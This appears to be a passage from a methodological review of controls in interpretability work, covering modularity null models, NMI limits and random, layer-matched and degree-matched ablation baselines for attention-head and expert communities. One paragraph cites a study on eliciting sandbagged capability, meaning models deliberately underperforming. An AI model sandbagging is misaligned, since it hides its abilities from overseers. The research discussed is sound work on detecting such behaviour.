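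Keeping 10% of the edges leaves about 200 among 64 experts. A random graph of this size can be partitioned with a modularity of about 0.35, so high modularity alone doesn't show that the clusters exceed chance here either. Lee and colleagues say they validated their communities against a null model that preserves the marginals, which for this table would include how often the router chooses each expert. They also report that another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, spreads its tokens so evenly that it has little community structure to preserve.

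A control experiment by Lee and colleagues shows the limits of comparing communities by NMI. During training, they forced tokens to go to experts chosen from a scrambled version of the original router's preferences. On mathematics data, the average benchmark score fell to 3.6, compared with 28.3 for their own method, which gently steers the router towards its original choices. But this model's communities had an NMI of 0.642 with the original ones, slightly higher than the 0.631 for their method. They attribute this to the limited resolution of NMI on weakly clustered graphs. Without the NMI of unrelated partitions for comparison, a value of 0.63 does not show that training preserved the communities.

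### Random heads as controls for ablation

Researchers can also ablate a community, by switching off its members or replacing their output with a constant, and compare the damage with the damage from ablating random sets of heads. Wang did this for the 30-head community containing the five induction heads. To measure copying, Wang gave GPT-2 Small a random token sequence followed by an exact repeat and recorded how much better the model predicted the repeat.

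Ablating the community removed 94.7% of this advantage. Ablating each of five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so any set that contained them would have had a large effect. But ablating only the community's other 25 heads removed 72.9%, which suggests that the community contains other heads involved in copying. A researcher could test the community's boundary more directly by keeping the five induction heads in every random set and replacing only the other 25.

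Layer-matched controls can fail when a community is large. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding community has 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched random sets therefore had to include 222 of its members, and they removed 90.5% of the advantage. Sets of the same size drawn only from outside the community removed 2.9%, but did not match its layers.

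Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ablated communities found from co-activation. A head counted as active on a text if its largest attention weight was above the head's own median. Every head was therefore active on about half of the 2,000 texts, so none could become a hub by being active more often. Xu fitted an Ising model, as described in the previous section, clustered the couplings, and selected one promising community for each test. The table gives the resulting change in the model's loss, its average prediction error, for two models without experts:

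| Model and text | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Five random sets (mean ± standard deviation) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |

Each community did more damage than any of its five random sets. With only five sets, the p-value for each test is 1/6, or 0.17, whatever the z-score. If the four tests were independent, the chance of the community coming first in all of them would be about 0.0008, so together they are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

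The z-score of 36 is a poor guide to the size of the effect. As Xu points out, it is so high because the five random sets had nearly identical effects, and the damage was smaller than in OLMo's test on artificial text. A difference in layers may also have raised the z-score. The community on natural text lies entirely in layers 0 and 1, while Xu's general procedure draws random heads from the whole model. On artificial text, where the community and the random sets all came from layer 0, the z-score was only 1.8.

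Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They selected heads by changes in their edges within communities, and compared the effect of ablating them with the average effect of random sets of the same size, drawing 20 sets of each of three kinds:

| Random sets | What they match | Explanation they test |
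|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the whole model | Number of heads | Ablating any heads has this effect |
| Layer-matched | Number of heads in each layer | The method only found the right layers |
| Degree-matched | The heads' degrees in the graph | Only the number of edges matters |

Degree matching matters because a method that selects heads from a graph can favour hubs, which may affect the output more than other heads whether or not they form a cluster. It controls for degree in ablation tests, as the configuration model does for modularity. A degree-matched set can still come from different layers than the selected heads, so the strictest control would match both degree and layer, as far as the number of heads allows.

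Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, divided the components of Llama models into communities according to the skills they support. Compared with training random sets of the same size, training only the components in a relevant community changed their weights more but did not clearly lead to higher accuracy.

Xu's fifth test used natural text and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model whose communities did not match known types of heads when Xu analysed all texts together. Xu divided the texts into four groups by the experts they used and clustered the heads separately in each group. In one group, the match with known types had an adjusted Rand index of 0.191. For ten random divisions of the texts, the highest index in any group averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The z-score is 3.05, but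 the p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, which is the lowest possible with only ten random divisions.

When Xu ablated a community of 22 heads from this group, the model's loss fell by 0.65 on the texts in which Xu had found the community and by 1.25 on the others, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for random sets. Xu concludes that the community is not a circuit, because removing a circuit should make predictions worse. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since on the first group of texts the model's raw score for the correct token also fell, by 1.5, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria.
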